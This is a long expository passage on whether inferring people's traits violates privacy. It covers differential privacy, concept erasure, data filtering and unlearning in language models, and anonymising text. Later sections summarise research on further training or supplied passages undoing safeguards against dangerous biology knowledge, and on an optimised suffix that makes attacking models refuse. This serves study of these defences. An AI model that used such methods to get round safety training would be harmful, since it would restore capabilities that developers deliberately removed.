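Suppose a retailer predicts from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, and such predictions are right 95% of the time. If she never joined the registry, she isn't in the data from which the retailer learned the pattern, and the retailer already knows what she bought. Two premises of the argument therefore hold, and forbidding the prediction would hardly damage science. Yet the retailer learns almost as much about whether she is pregnant as it would from reading her medical file. She wanted to keep the pregnancy private, and the file mattered to her mainly because it recorded the pregnancy, which weakens the defense that nobody opened the file. This case is the most damaging to the view that statistical inference never violates privacy. The best reply is that the violation lies in reusing purchase data that she gave the retailer in order to buy things.

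Suppose an agency denies someone a benefit because a model overestimated their income. Nobody has learned a secret, so this isn't a disclosure. If a clerk had caused the same loss by mistyping a figure, most people would call it an error, not a privacy violation. Mühlhoff's definition would still cover the case if the model made its prediction without the person's knowledge. That seems to stretch the meaning of "privacy", although the person may have to reveal private information to correct the mistake.

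Although the women on the registry chose to give their due dates, their consent cannot justify what the retailer does to the customer outside the registry. If the retailer had instead learned the same pattern by secretly reading those women's medical files, it would have wronged them, but the customer would be exactly as exposed.

These cases help separate the roles of accuracy, sensitivity and use. Accuracy doesn't make an inference wrongful, since a near-certain guess that someone owns a toothbrush harms nobody, while a false guess about their income can harm them. It mostly affects the kind of wrong, because a correct inference can expose someone and a false one can lead to mistreatment. Sensitive inferences can do more harm, but patients usually want their doctors to make them.

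Whether inferring a trait violates privacy depends most on how the inference is used. In a case about school board elections in East Ramapo, New York, key evidence came from the race-prediction method that Kenny and colleagues tested. The whole district elected all nine members, and the board was often entirely White although 35% of eligible voters were Black or Hispanic. After the court ruled for the plaintiffs, the district switched to electing members from separate areas. But a landlord could use the same predictions, with the same accuracy, to turn away Black applicants.

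How an inference is used may not fully determine whether it violates privacy. Someone who secretly reads a diary violates the writer's privacy even if they never act on what they read. Many people would feel that a retailer does something similar when it works out that a customer is pregnant, even if it does nothing with the information. This reaction is strongest when the inference is both sensitive and nearly certain, and it weakens as the probability drops towards the 15% that the insurer assigns to Maria.

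### What a panel of experts agreed

Researchers who measure privacy have largely settled on the narrower sense of the word. For *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues asked 13 technical experts how to evaluate synthetic data, which is artificial records drawn from a model of real ones. The experts scored a list of statements anonymously over three rounds, seeing the group's earlier scores before each new vote.

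Thirteen experts rated a statement that meaningful attribute disclosure applies only to people in the dataset, and that penalising accurate predictions about anyone else "requires a broader ethical framework". In the final round, 10 strongly agreed, one agreed, one was neutral and one disagreed. Eleven had also agreed in the first round, but only seven of them strongly. All 13 supported a related recommendation to compare an attack's accuracy on people in the data with its accuracy on people outside it.

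Pilgram and colleagues found no counterargument to the statement in the experts' comments, so they do not know why one expert disagreed. They suggest that the expert may have relied on a legal analysis that treats some inferences about people outside the data as violations, or on the literature on collective privacy. The expert might also have objected to the phrase about a broader framework, or misunderstood the statement. Because the statement combines a claim about measurement with a claim about ethics, we cannot tell from a single vote which one an expert rejected.

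The result is good evidence of how specialists use the term "attribute disclosure", but much weaker evidence of whether an inference wrongs someone outside the data. Pilgram and colleagues chose experts for their technical knowledge and did not include patients' representatives or members of ethics committees. They state that releasing and analysing data can harm people outside the dataset, and that measures of disclosure cannot detect this harm.

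### The word and the cost

The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is only about words by dropping the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Much of the dispute over inferring traits disappears without the word "privacy". Bun and colleagues and their critics can agree that the conclusion about Maria does not depend on her record, that differential privacy permits it, and that it may cost her money. The census dispute also shrinks once Kenny and colleagues accept that the predictions do not breach differential privacy.

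The choice of word still matters because institutions use it in their promises. If the Census Bureau tells people that it protects their privacy, many will take this to mean that its data do not help anyone work out their race. If ε is small enough, a more accurate promise would be that answering the census adds little to what others can learn about a person.

The test does not settle who should bear the cost of what researchers learn. Suppose that each case of lung disease costs an insurer $10,000, that half its customers smoke, and that the rates are the same as in the study. Before the study, the insurer knows only that 8% of its customers will fall ill, so it charges everyone $800 to cover its costs. After the study, it charges smokers $1,500 and non-smokers $100. It collects the same total, but each smoker now pays $700 more and each non-smoker $700 less.

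Blocking the study would leave premiums equal, but people would not learn that smoking is dangerous, and some would die as a result. Allowing the study but forbidding the insurer to use the finding would let people learn of the danger, while non-smokers would keep paying $700 more than their own expected cost. Allowing the insurer to use the finding would shift that cost to smokers, including those who stayed out of the study.

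Some people will think it fair for smokers to pay higher insurance premiums because they chose to smoke. If a gene caused the same difference in risk, the insurer would calculate the same premium, but far fewer people would accept it because nobody chooses their genes. Differential privacy would apply in the same way to a study of smoking and a study of the gene.

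## Removing a trait from what the model learns

A regulator who wants to stop insurers from guessing a particular trait could require developers to remove that trait from their models. Differential privacy would not achieve this, because it hides individual records but keeps the patterns they share. A guarantee that protects people the model never saw would have to cover the model's representation of a person, which is the list of numbers the model computes from that person's data before making a prediction. Under this guarantee, nobody could use the representation to guess the trait more accurately than by giving the more common answer for everyone.

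### Independence and near-independence

In mathematical terms, the representation Z must be statistically independent of the trait S:

Pr[Z = z | S = yes] = Pr[Z = z | S = no] for every possible representation z

The likelihood ratio is then 1, so seeing the representation doesn't change an observer's odds that a person has the trait. This guarantee protects one person's trait, while attribute privacy hides a property of a whole dataset or population. The guarantee is also defined over a population, so it protects participants and outsiders from that population equally.

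Real methods make the representation only approximately independent of the trait. The total variation distance, d, measures the remaining dependence. It is the largest difference, over all sets of representations, between the probability that the representation of someone with the trait is in the set and the same probability for someone without the trait. It is 0 under independence and 1 if the representation always reveals the trait.

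A small d limits every predictor, however clever. A predictor says "yes" to some set of representations, so it can say "yes" to people with the trait at most d more often than to people without it. Suppose a share p of people have the trait, with p no more than a half, and the predictor wrongly says "yes" to a share a of those who lack it. Its accuracy is at most

(1 − p)(1 − a) + p(a + d) = 1 − p + pd − a(1 − 2p)

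which is largest when a is 0. No predictor can therefore beat the base rate by more than pd. With p = 30% and d = 0.1, the best possible accuracy is 73% instead of 70%.

A small overall difference can still leave a few people severely exposed, as with the mechanism that publishes one random record in full. With d = 0.1, one in ten people with the trait could have representations that people without it never have. Protecting everyone requires a limit on the ratio of the two probabilities for every z, as in inferential privacy.

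Independence also assumes that the observer has no relevant information besides the representation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two traits that behave like separate fair coin tosses. A representation that records only whether the two match is independent of each trait, but anyone who knows one trait can use it to work out the other.

### Training against an adversary

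One way to seek independence is to train the model against an opponent. The model has an encoder, which produces the representation, and a classifier, which uses it for the main task. A third network, the adversary, tries to predict the trait from the representation. At each step the training program adjusts the adversary to make fewer mistakes. It adjusts the encoder and the classifier to reduce

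(error on the task) − λ × (adversary's error on the trait)

where λ sets how much hiding the trait matters. In practice, the program reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before passing it back to the encoder, so whatever would have helped the adversary now hinders it.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. The tasks were to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative and whether it mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that guessing any trait at random would be right half the time. During training the adversary's accuracy stayed close to 50%, which suggested that the trait had been removed. They then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker, with the same design as the adversary, on the finished representations.

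| Task | Trait | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The attacker's accuracy for sentiment and race was even higher, at 59.7%, on tweets not used in the training. Using larger adversaries, giving the adversary more weight, and using several adversaries at once each helped somewhat, but none removed the traits completely.

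Adversarial training can therefore test whether a trait has been removed, but it can't prove it. If the adversary were the best possible predictor and still did no better than chance, the representation would be independent of the trait. But a real adversary is a single network partway through its own training, and the encoder only has to keep that network from predicting the trait. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) also reports that stronger censoring did not help, and that models can learn to recognise traits that are not represented in the training data at all. A developer has no examples of such a trait to train an adversary on.

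### Linear concept erasure

*LEACE* (2023) comes with a theorem. The method edits representations after training. It first rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, then removes each person's component along the directions correlated with the trait (only one for a yes-or-no trait), and finally undoes the rescaling. Afterwards, people with and without the trait have the same average representation. Of all linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the representations least, measured by the average squared change.

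The theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

1. The groups have the same average representation.
2. No number in the representation has any covariance with the trait.
3. No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex measure of loss.

A linear predictor multiplies each number in the representation by a fixed weight and adds the results. Its average output for a group therefore equals its output for the group's average representation. With a convex loss, varying the outputs within a group around their average never reduces the expected loss. So if the two groups have the same average representation, a linear predictor can do no better than give everyone the same output.

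This guarantee is weaker than independence. Suppose half of a population has a trait and the representation is a single number, which is −1 or +1 equally often for people with the trait and always 0 for people without it. Both groups average 0, so the theorem applies, and logistic regression, a standard linear method, would give everyone a 50% probability of having the trait. Yet the rule "yes if the number is above 0.5" is right 75% of the time, because the theorem limits expected loss, not the accuracy of a cutoff. A rule based on the distance from 0 is always right.

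Removing a trait works well against linear attackers. *LEACE* reports an experiment on short biographies processed by BERT, an early language model. After gender was removed, logistic regression could predict it no better than chance, while accuracy in predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Nonlinear attackers are much better than linear ones at recovering a trait after LEACE has been applied. A study by He and colleagues tested LEACE on pictures of faces, using four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the trait to hide. The study scored attackers by AUROC, the probability that an attacker ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the data used to calculate the edit, a linear attacker scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem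 requires. On faces of people outside that data, linear attackers scored 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

The guarantee is therefore exact only for the people whose data went into calculating the edit. For everyone else it holds approximately, and the approximation improves as the sample grows. This is awkward for a method meant to protect outsiders, though the gap in protection was small compared with what nonlinear attackers recovered.

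Researchers have tried to extend erasure to nonlinear attackers, which *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called largely an open problem. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove nonlinear dependence gradually and measure how much usefulness the representation loses at each stage. They find that representations from more capable models lose less, because those models separate concepts better. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a nonlinear guarantee for a representation that is independent of the trait but can be combined with it to reconstruct the original. The guarantee holds only to the extent that training achieves this independence. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can defeat every nonlinear attacker without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail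 how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the trait in encrypted form, and no feasible test would find it.

### The cost when the trait is correlated with the task

Even perfect removal of a trait limits how accurate predictions can be when the outcome is more common in one group than the other. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a yes-or-no prediction is independent of group membership, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates for the outcome.

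Suppose 30% of group A and 60% of group B have some outcome. If the representation is independent of group, any prediction made from it says "yes" equally often in both groups. Call that share q. In group A, the share of "yes" predictions differs from the share of true cases by |q − 0.3|, and at least that many predictions must be wrong. In group B, at least |q − 0.6| must be wrong. Since q cannot be close to both figures,

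error in A + error in B ≥ |q − 0.3| + |q − 0.6| ≥ 0.3

With q = 45%, at least 15% of predictions are wrong in each group. With q = 30%, every prediction in group A can be right while at least 30% of those in group B are wrong. If B is a tenth of the population, the overall error could then be as low as 3%, so a developer who checks only that figure might not notice that all the errors are in group B.

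If the representation is only nearly independent of the trait, the lower bound on the total error falls by the amount of dependence allowed. For example, if the representation's distribution differs between the groups by d = 0.1, the errors must add up to at least 0.2 instead of 0.3.

Zhao and Gordon also measured how much accuracy is lost when adversarial training is used to hide sex from a model that predicts whether an American adult earns at least $50,000. In their data, 31% of men and 11% of women earned that much.

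| Weight on the adversary | Gap between men and women in "high earner" predictions | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 27.5% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 28.6% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 29.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 36.0% |

Most of the gap disappeared with a two-percentage-point increase in error. Removing the trait more aggressively then added another 6.5 points of error for almost no benefit. Most of the actual error came from the difficulty of predicting income at all, not from the bound, which at a weight of 5 requires the errors to sum to only about 16.5%.

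The bound becomes severe when the trait is nearly the same as what the model predicts. A developer could hide Maria's smoking from a model that predicts lung disease, but not her illness. The disease's rate is 100% among people who have it and 0% among those who don't, so if the developer hid it, the model's error rates in the two groups would sum to at least 1, which a coin toss achieves.

He and colleagues found a milder version of this conflict in chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the trait to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which shows that the patient has been treated. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE forces a linear model to give both groups the same average score, so the model underrates treated patients with the condition. The linear model's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung fell from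 0.907 to 0.731. A small neural network lost only about 0.02, since it could recover information that LEACE had hidden from linear models.

LEACE also left much of the trait in place. An attacker who knew each patient's diagnosis could still distinguish patients with tubes from others with the same diagnosis, scoring 0.771, down from 0.870 before the edit. He et al. prove that some of this leakage is unavoidable. When trait and task are correlated, no representation that keeps linear information about the task can equalise the averages both across the whole population and among people with the same diagnosis.

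Their own variant equalises only the averages among people with the same diagnosis. It restored the linear model's score to 0.865, and the attacker who knew the diagnosis did no better than before. The variant deliberately keeps whatever the diagnosis reveals about the tube, which makes sense if the recipient is entitled to learn the diagnosis. It would not help a patient who wanted to hide the tube from someone who could infer it from the diagnosis.

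### Why a guarantee cannot cover every trait

All these methods need someone to specify which trait to remove. A stronger guarantee would cover every trait at once, but a short proof shows that only a useless representation can satisfy it.

Let X be the complete description of a person, and suppose that the representation Z is independent of every yes-or-no fact about them. Choose any possible description x. "This person's description is x" is a yes-or-no fact, so Z must be independent of it, and therefore

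Pr[Z = z | X = x] = Pr[Z = z] for every z

Since x could be any description, the representation has the same distribution for every person. It is either constant or pure noise, so no prediction made from it can beat the base rate. (The same argument works for descriptions that vary continuously, with sets of descriptions in place of single ones.) Exempting the task is impossible, because "this model would classify this person as high-risk" is also a yes-or-no fact about the person.

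A guarantee for a list of traits is still possible, but removing the traits one at a time may not be enough. A representation that records whether two traits match can be independent of each trait and still reveal something about the pair, so the developer has to make the representation independent of all the traits jointly. Ten yes-or-no traits have 1,024 combinations, and many may be too rare in the data to check.

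In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) ask whether a weaker guarantee could work. It would let the representation reveal everything that the answer to the task reveals, and limit only anything it reveals beyond that. Their measure builds on maximal leakage, which Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) define in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* as the largest factor by which an observation can raise the chance of correctly guessing any function of the data.

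The modest promise also fails if a person's data never fully determines the correct answer. Suppose the representation raises accuracy on the task from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. Then there is some attribute that an observer becomes at least 1.8 times as likely to guess correctly, even if the observer already knew the answer to the task. If the data does determine the answer, the developer can avoid the problem by releasing only the answer.

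The attribute exposed under the theorem may be one nobody cares about, so Stadler and colleagues looked for exposure of ordinary attributes. They used photographs labelled with 12 attributes, such as smiling, pale skin and sex. They trained models on one attribute at a time and used adversarial training to suppress whichever other attribute leaked most. They found what they call a "whack-a-mole" effect, in which an attacker every time gained more on some remaining attribute than the model gained on its own task.

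### Filtering the training data

Developers of language models can instead remove the material that would teach a model a pattern. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models with 6.9 billion parameters from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a classifier to decide whether to keep some of these documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous material but showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects.

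Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents. They trained a small classifier to mark medical tokens, which they replaced with a blank marker. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold cut in computing power. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but it did only slightly worse in biology and no worse in more distant subjects.

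These results are strong, but they come from tests, and no theorem limits how much a model can still learn from the remaining text. They also concern topics, whereas predicting a person's traits often relies on patterns that aren't tied to any topic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents and fails for diffuse tendencies such as toxicity. By that reasoning, a filter might remove the link between a rare symptom and a disease, but it would have much more trouble removing the link between a writer's vocabulary and age, because almost any text is evidence of that link.

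Elazar and Goldberg illustrate the difficulty with DeepMoji, a model trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which emoji belongs with a sentence. Its training data had no labels for race, gender or age to filter out. An attacker could still use its representations to predict race with 85% accuracy and gender and age with 67%, where guessing would give 50%. The race labels used to measure accuracy were estimates based partly on vocabulary, so the 85% figure overstates how well the attacker could predict race.

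### Why removal may not last

A filtered model can still use what a person tells it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when given a passage containing the answer. Similarly, someone could paste the smoking study's results into a prompt, add that Maria smokes, and ask for her risk. A second safeguard, Circuit Breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, and it prevented the models from using such passages. But none of the combinations of safeguards they tried withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the passage.

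Models can also reconstruct a missing pattern from scattered evidence. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and others trained language models on examples that each hinted at a hidden fact without stating it. In one task, the examples gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities, and the model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris. It did so without writing out any reasoning, and GPT-4 was better at such tasks than the older GPT-3.5. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models also use facts stated in earlier training data to explain examples they are given later. A filter that removes every sentence linking smoking to lung disease might therefore leave enough separate facts about smokers, hospitals and causes of death for a capable model to infer the link. These experiments used small, artificial facts, so they show that models can make such inferences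 but not how often this would defeat a real filter.

Further training is the most thoroughly tested threat. It matters most when developers publish a model's parameters, because anyone can then continue training it. It has been especially damaging to unlearning, in which a developer alters a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never learned something. RMU, a common unlearning method, pushes the model's representations of the unwanted subject towards a random direction while trying to keep its other representations unchanged. Rathi and Radford needed only a thirteenth as much training text to undo RMU as to undo token filtering.

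Filtering held up much better in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. Their filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the dangerous subject, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards. Even harmless training on encyclopedia articles quickly undid Circuit Breaking, but it did not make the filtered models any better at the dangerous subject.

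In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model to the level of an unfiltered one. The results below are for models with about a billion parameters.

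| Method | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made the attack about 20 times as long, and its advantage grew with model size. But the longer attack still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tried confining unwanted knowledge to part of a model during training so that a developer could remove it afterwards. Undoing the removal took as many steps as undoing strict filtering.

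Filtering looks far weaker in this table than in *Deep Ignorance*, mainly because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical articles, which probably depends partly on learning the articles' style. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a larger model could answer specialist questions. The second test is more relevant to dangerous subjects, since an attacker needs correct answers.

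An attacker who wants to infer things about people may have an easier task than either test suggests. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to retraining a model on dangerous biology is getting expert material, and note that one harmless substitute dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. An insurer, by contrast, already has thousands of customers' records that include the outcomes. Jayaraman and Evans found that attackers with enough records of their own do not need the model, so removing the pattern from it would not stop them.

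Removal is most durable when the recipient gets fixed representations instead of the model. If a hospital publishes representations that really are independent of a trait, no later computation on them alone can recover the trait, for the same reason that post-processing cannot weaken differential privacy. A general-purpose model instead computes a new representation of Maria from whatever the user writes about her, which may include the trait itself or the pattern that the developer removed.

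## Limiting what the model is told about a person

To reach its conclusion about Maria, the insurer needs to know both that smoking is linked to lung disease and that she smokes. Removing the link from one model does little if the insurer can learn it elsewhere, but hiding that Maria smokes works however well the insurer knows the link. If it knows only that half its customers smoke, it has to use the average risk of 8%. Refusing to say whether she smokes may not be enough, though, because an insurer may suspect that smokers are more likely to refuse.

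### Randomising an answer before anyone sees it

Local differential privacy adds randomness to each person's data before it leaves their device. Google, Microsoft and Apple have collected user data this way. *The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (Jayawardana, Ulukus and colleagues, 2025) defines it by the same inequality as ordinary differential privacy, but compares any two values that one person's data could have instead of two datasets. Maria is an outsider to the smoking study, but this guarantee covers her because the data being released is her own answer.

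The output can therefore multiply an observer's odds between any two values by at most e^ε. What a model has learned from other people may affect the observer's starting odds, but it cannot raise that limit.

The classic example is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. Maria answers truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is about 73% at ε = 1, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. A "yes" is then 0.731/0.269 = 2.72 times as likely from a smoker as from a non-smoker. An observer who initially gave Maria a 50% chance of being a smoker would raise that to 73% after a "yes" or lower it to 27% after a "no".

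Researchers can still learn about the population from such answers, because they know how many false ones to expect. With 10,000 respondents, their estimate of the number of smokers would typically be off by about 96 people. Someone who had all the true answers could publish the count at the same ε with a typical error of one or two people.

### Ten answers instead of one

Most predictions use more than one feature. If Maria randomises ten answers at ε = 1 each, the total ε under composition is 10, and the odds can change by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. An observer who starts at even odds could become 99.995% certain, so the guarantee barely limits what they can infer about her.

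The actual leakage depends on how closely the features are related. In the extreme case, all ten features always match the trait the observer wants to know. The observer could then go by the majority of the ten randomised answers and be right about 93% of the time, compared with 73% for a single answer. Loosely related features would reveal less, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this.

Maria could keep the total at 1 by setting ε = 0.1 for each answer, but then she would tell the truth only 52.5% of the time, little better than a coin toss. *Frequency Estimation of Correlated Multi-attribute Data under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) proposes using the whole privacy budget on one randomly chosen attribute and filling in the others from estimated correlations. This produces better population statistics than earlier methods, but Maria's other nine values would be guesses based on one noisy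 answer.

A doctor's model would do no better with these answers than an insurer's would. But Maria can choose to give her doctor her true answers, whereas a developer who removes a pattern from a model removes it for everyone who uses that model.

### A trait that the person never reports

The insurer wants to know whether Maria has lung disease, and her answer about smoking is evidence. Suppose it already knows the disease rates from the study. A truthful "yes" would raise its estimate that she is ill from 8% to 15%, but a randomised "yes" at ε = 1 raises it only to 11%. A randomised "no" lowers it to about 5%.

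Jayawardana and colleagues prove that a randomised feature can never reveal more about a correlated trait than its own ε allows. The leakage also levels off as ε grows. Maria's answer can change the odds of illness by a factor of at most 1.74 at ε = 1. However large ε is, the factor never exceeds 8.6, the change a truthful "no" would produce.

They measured this levelling off in more than 200,000 labelled photographs of faces, using three features to infer a person's sex. Smiling revealed almost nothing. Wearing a necklace could change the odds by a factor of about 11 once ε passed 6, and a beard revealed more. Leakage can also depend on which of two attributes is disclosed and which is inferred. In a dataset of heart patients and healthy people, with ε = 1, a randomised answer about heart disease could change the odds between two cholesterol levels by a factor of 1.40, while a randomised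 cholesterol level could change the odds of heart disease by a factor of only 1.19.

Jayawardana and colleagues estimate the total leakage from several features by adding up what each reveals separately. This sum can be too low, although they describe it as an upper bound. Suppose someone has a trait exactly when two of their features differ, and the features are like two separate fair coin tosses. Neither feature reveals anything about the trait alone, so the sum is zero. But the two answers together, each randomised at ε = 1, can change the odds that the person has the trait by a factor of 1.54. Adding the two ε values gives a valid but much looser limit, a factor of 7.4.

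These calculations also depend on knowing the correlations. Jayawardana, Ulukus and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency Triad*, warn that probabilities taken from public or older data rarely match those of the people being surveyed, and that using them can understate the leakage. They instead assume a margin of error, such as 10% of each probability, and calculate a limit that allows for it. The limit is reliable only if the margin is large enough to cover the actual error.

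### What does not pass through the randomiser

The guarantee covers only the information Maria randomises. Suppose a friend posts a photograph that is 20 times as likely to exist if she smokes. An insurer who started at even odds would then be 95% sure she smokes, and a randomised "no" from her would lower that only to 88%. Street cameras and public records can undo her protection in the same way.

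Repeated questions weaken the guarantee here too, since an app that keeps asking whether Maria smokes can take her most common answer as the true one. She can prevent this by randomising her answer once and repeating it each time the app asks.

### Rewriting text to remove clues

Randomising what someone writes is much harder. If a whole message had to meet the definition at a small ε, any two messages would have to produce nearly the same outputs, and readers would learn almost nothing from those outputs. A looser approach, DP-Prompt, has a language model paraphrase the text with unusually random word choices. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that DP-Prompt protected, on average, only about 30% of personal details from being inferred by a model.

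Conventional tools mask names, dates and places. One such tool masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers in a set of court judgments, but Oh and colleagues found that it protected only 33% of the personal details. The rest of the text still contained clues. For example, someone who mentions being nine when the first iPhone came out has revealed their age without stating it.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, use one model to find such clues and another to remove them. The first tries to infer the writer's traits and explains its reasoning. The second rewrites the passages that revealed those traits, and the first then attacks the new version. The researchers tested this on 426 real Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 in both roles and as the final attacker.

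| Text given to the attacker | Traits inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| Masked by Microsoft's Azure tool | 66.3% |
| Rewritten, three rounds | 45.3% |
| Rewritten, five rounds | 41.6% |

Specific facts were easiest to hide. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city 1.3% of the time but still named the right country 46% of the time. Some of the remaining correct guesses came from stereotypes. For example, the model guessed that an author who discussed shades of lipstick was a woman.

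In a separate test on invented posts, fifty people rated how well the rewrites preserved the original meaning on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three, which was still higher than the 0.47 for Azure's masking. Staab and colleagues say their method offers no guarantee against a more capable attacker or one with background knowledge.

Sending the original text to an outside company for rewriting would also expose it. Kim et al. (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, trained 8-billion-parameter models to do about as well as the GPT-4 anonymiser. *GRASP* (2026) also aims for a small model that can run on the user's own machine.

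### Making the attacking model refuse

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines two defences. The first, TRACE, refines the rewriting loop. It identifies the words a model weighs most heavily when inferring a trait, and prompts for a step-by-step explanation of how the text reveals that trait. The rewriting model then uses the words and the explanation to decide what to change.

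The second defence appends a short string of characters to the unchanged text to make the attacking model refuse to answer. A program finds the string by making up to 10,000 random changes and keeping those that make a reply beginning "I cannot" or "I apologize" more likely. The search needs access to the model's output probabilities, so Yan and colleagues tested this defence only on open models. The table shows how often attackers correctly inferred traits from invented comments, with GPT-4o doing the rewriting.

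| Attacking model | Original text | Earlier rewriting loop | TRACE | TRACE and suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 23.1% | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1% | 18.7% | 18.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 49.7% | 21.9% | 18.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 25.7% | 26.7% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 26.3% | 23.8% | not tested |

TRACE did about as well as the earlier loop against GPT-4o and Gemini, so most of the protection came from rewriting in general. TRACE's advantage was larger on real Reddit posts, where the earlier loop cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 78.6% to 41.4% and TRACE cut it to 30.0%.

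The near-zero figures in the last column overstate the protection. An attacker whose model refuses can still guess at random, which would be right about 13% to 14% of the time. The suffix is also easy to remove. When the attacker first had GPT-4o clean up text protected by the suffix alone, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 0% to 33.9%. A person reading the post would ignore the suffix.

TRACE's rewrites lose some meaning. A language model scored their quality at 81% to 87%, compared with 88% to 92% for the earlier loop. In one example, a man's fond memories of James Bond films became memories of "famous movies", and "a bloke in Montreal" became "a person in a city". The attacking model then guessed that the author was a woman, which counted as a success for the defence.

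### When a wrong guess is not protection

A model's wrong guess about a person can reveal as much as a right one. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) showed this by swapping gendered words in descriptions of patients, so that "he" became "she" and "wife" became "husband". The swap pushed an attacking model towards the wrong sex for 74% of patients, and common privacy measures rated the swapped text as safer than text with those words blacked out. But telling the model about the swap raised the average probability it gave to the correct sex from 25% to 77%.

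*IncogniText* (2024) reports that rewriting text to suggest a false trait cut leakage by more than 90%. But if such a tool always suggested the wrong value of a yes-or-no trait, anyone who knew that could reverse the guess. To hide the trait, the tool would have to choose the value at random, and sometimes suggest the true one. Randomised response does this, and its guarantee holds even when the observer knows the rule, because only the outcome of each random choice is secret.

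### How well people protect their own text

To hide a trait by rewriting their own text, people first have to notice what reveals it. In 48% of cases, participants in the study by Wang and colleagues recognised the trait that a model could infer, compared with 40% expected from random answers. They spotted clues to location 67% of the time but clues to occupation only 21% of the time. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

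ChatGPT's rewrites blocked the inference in 50% of cases, compared with 28% for participants given the same simple instructions. Rescriber, a tool designed to remove explicit personal details, blocked it in 24% of cases when it replaced those details with placeholders and 12% when it made them more general.

Wang and colleagues examined 124 of the participants' rewrites to see which strategies worked. Some rewrites used more than one.

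| Strategy | Share of rewrites using it | Share of those that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting the clue | 33% | 63% |
| Making it more general | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

The sample includes similar numbers of successes and failures by design, so these rates are higher than people would normally achieve. The last two rows also cover fewer than 15 rewrites each. Still, paraphrasing clearly did worst, because it tends to keep the clue. One participant tried to hide that the writer was a taxi driver by changing "driving them around" to "gave them rides". ChatGPT similarly replaced the name of a haunted palace in Munich with "a famous palace", and the model could still infer the city. A participant prevented that inference by calling the palace a "local ghost story spot".

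The participants worked on invented comments and knew the study was about privacy. They would have more reason to care about their own messages, but nobody would be prompting them to look for clues.

### People mentioned in someone else's text

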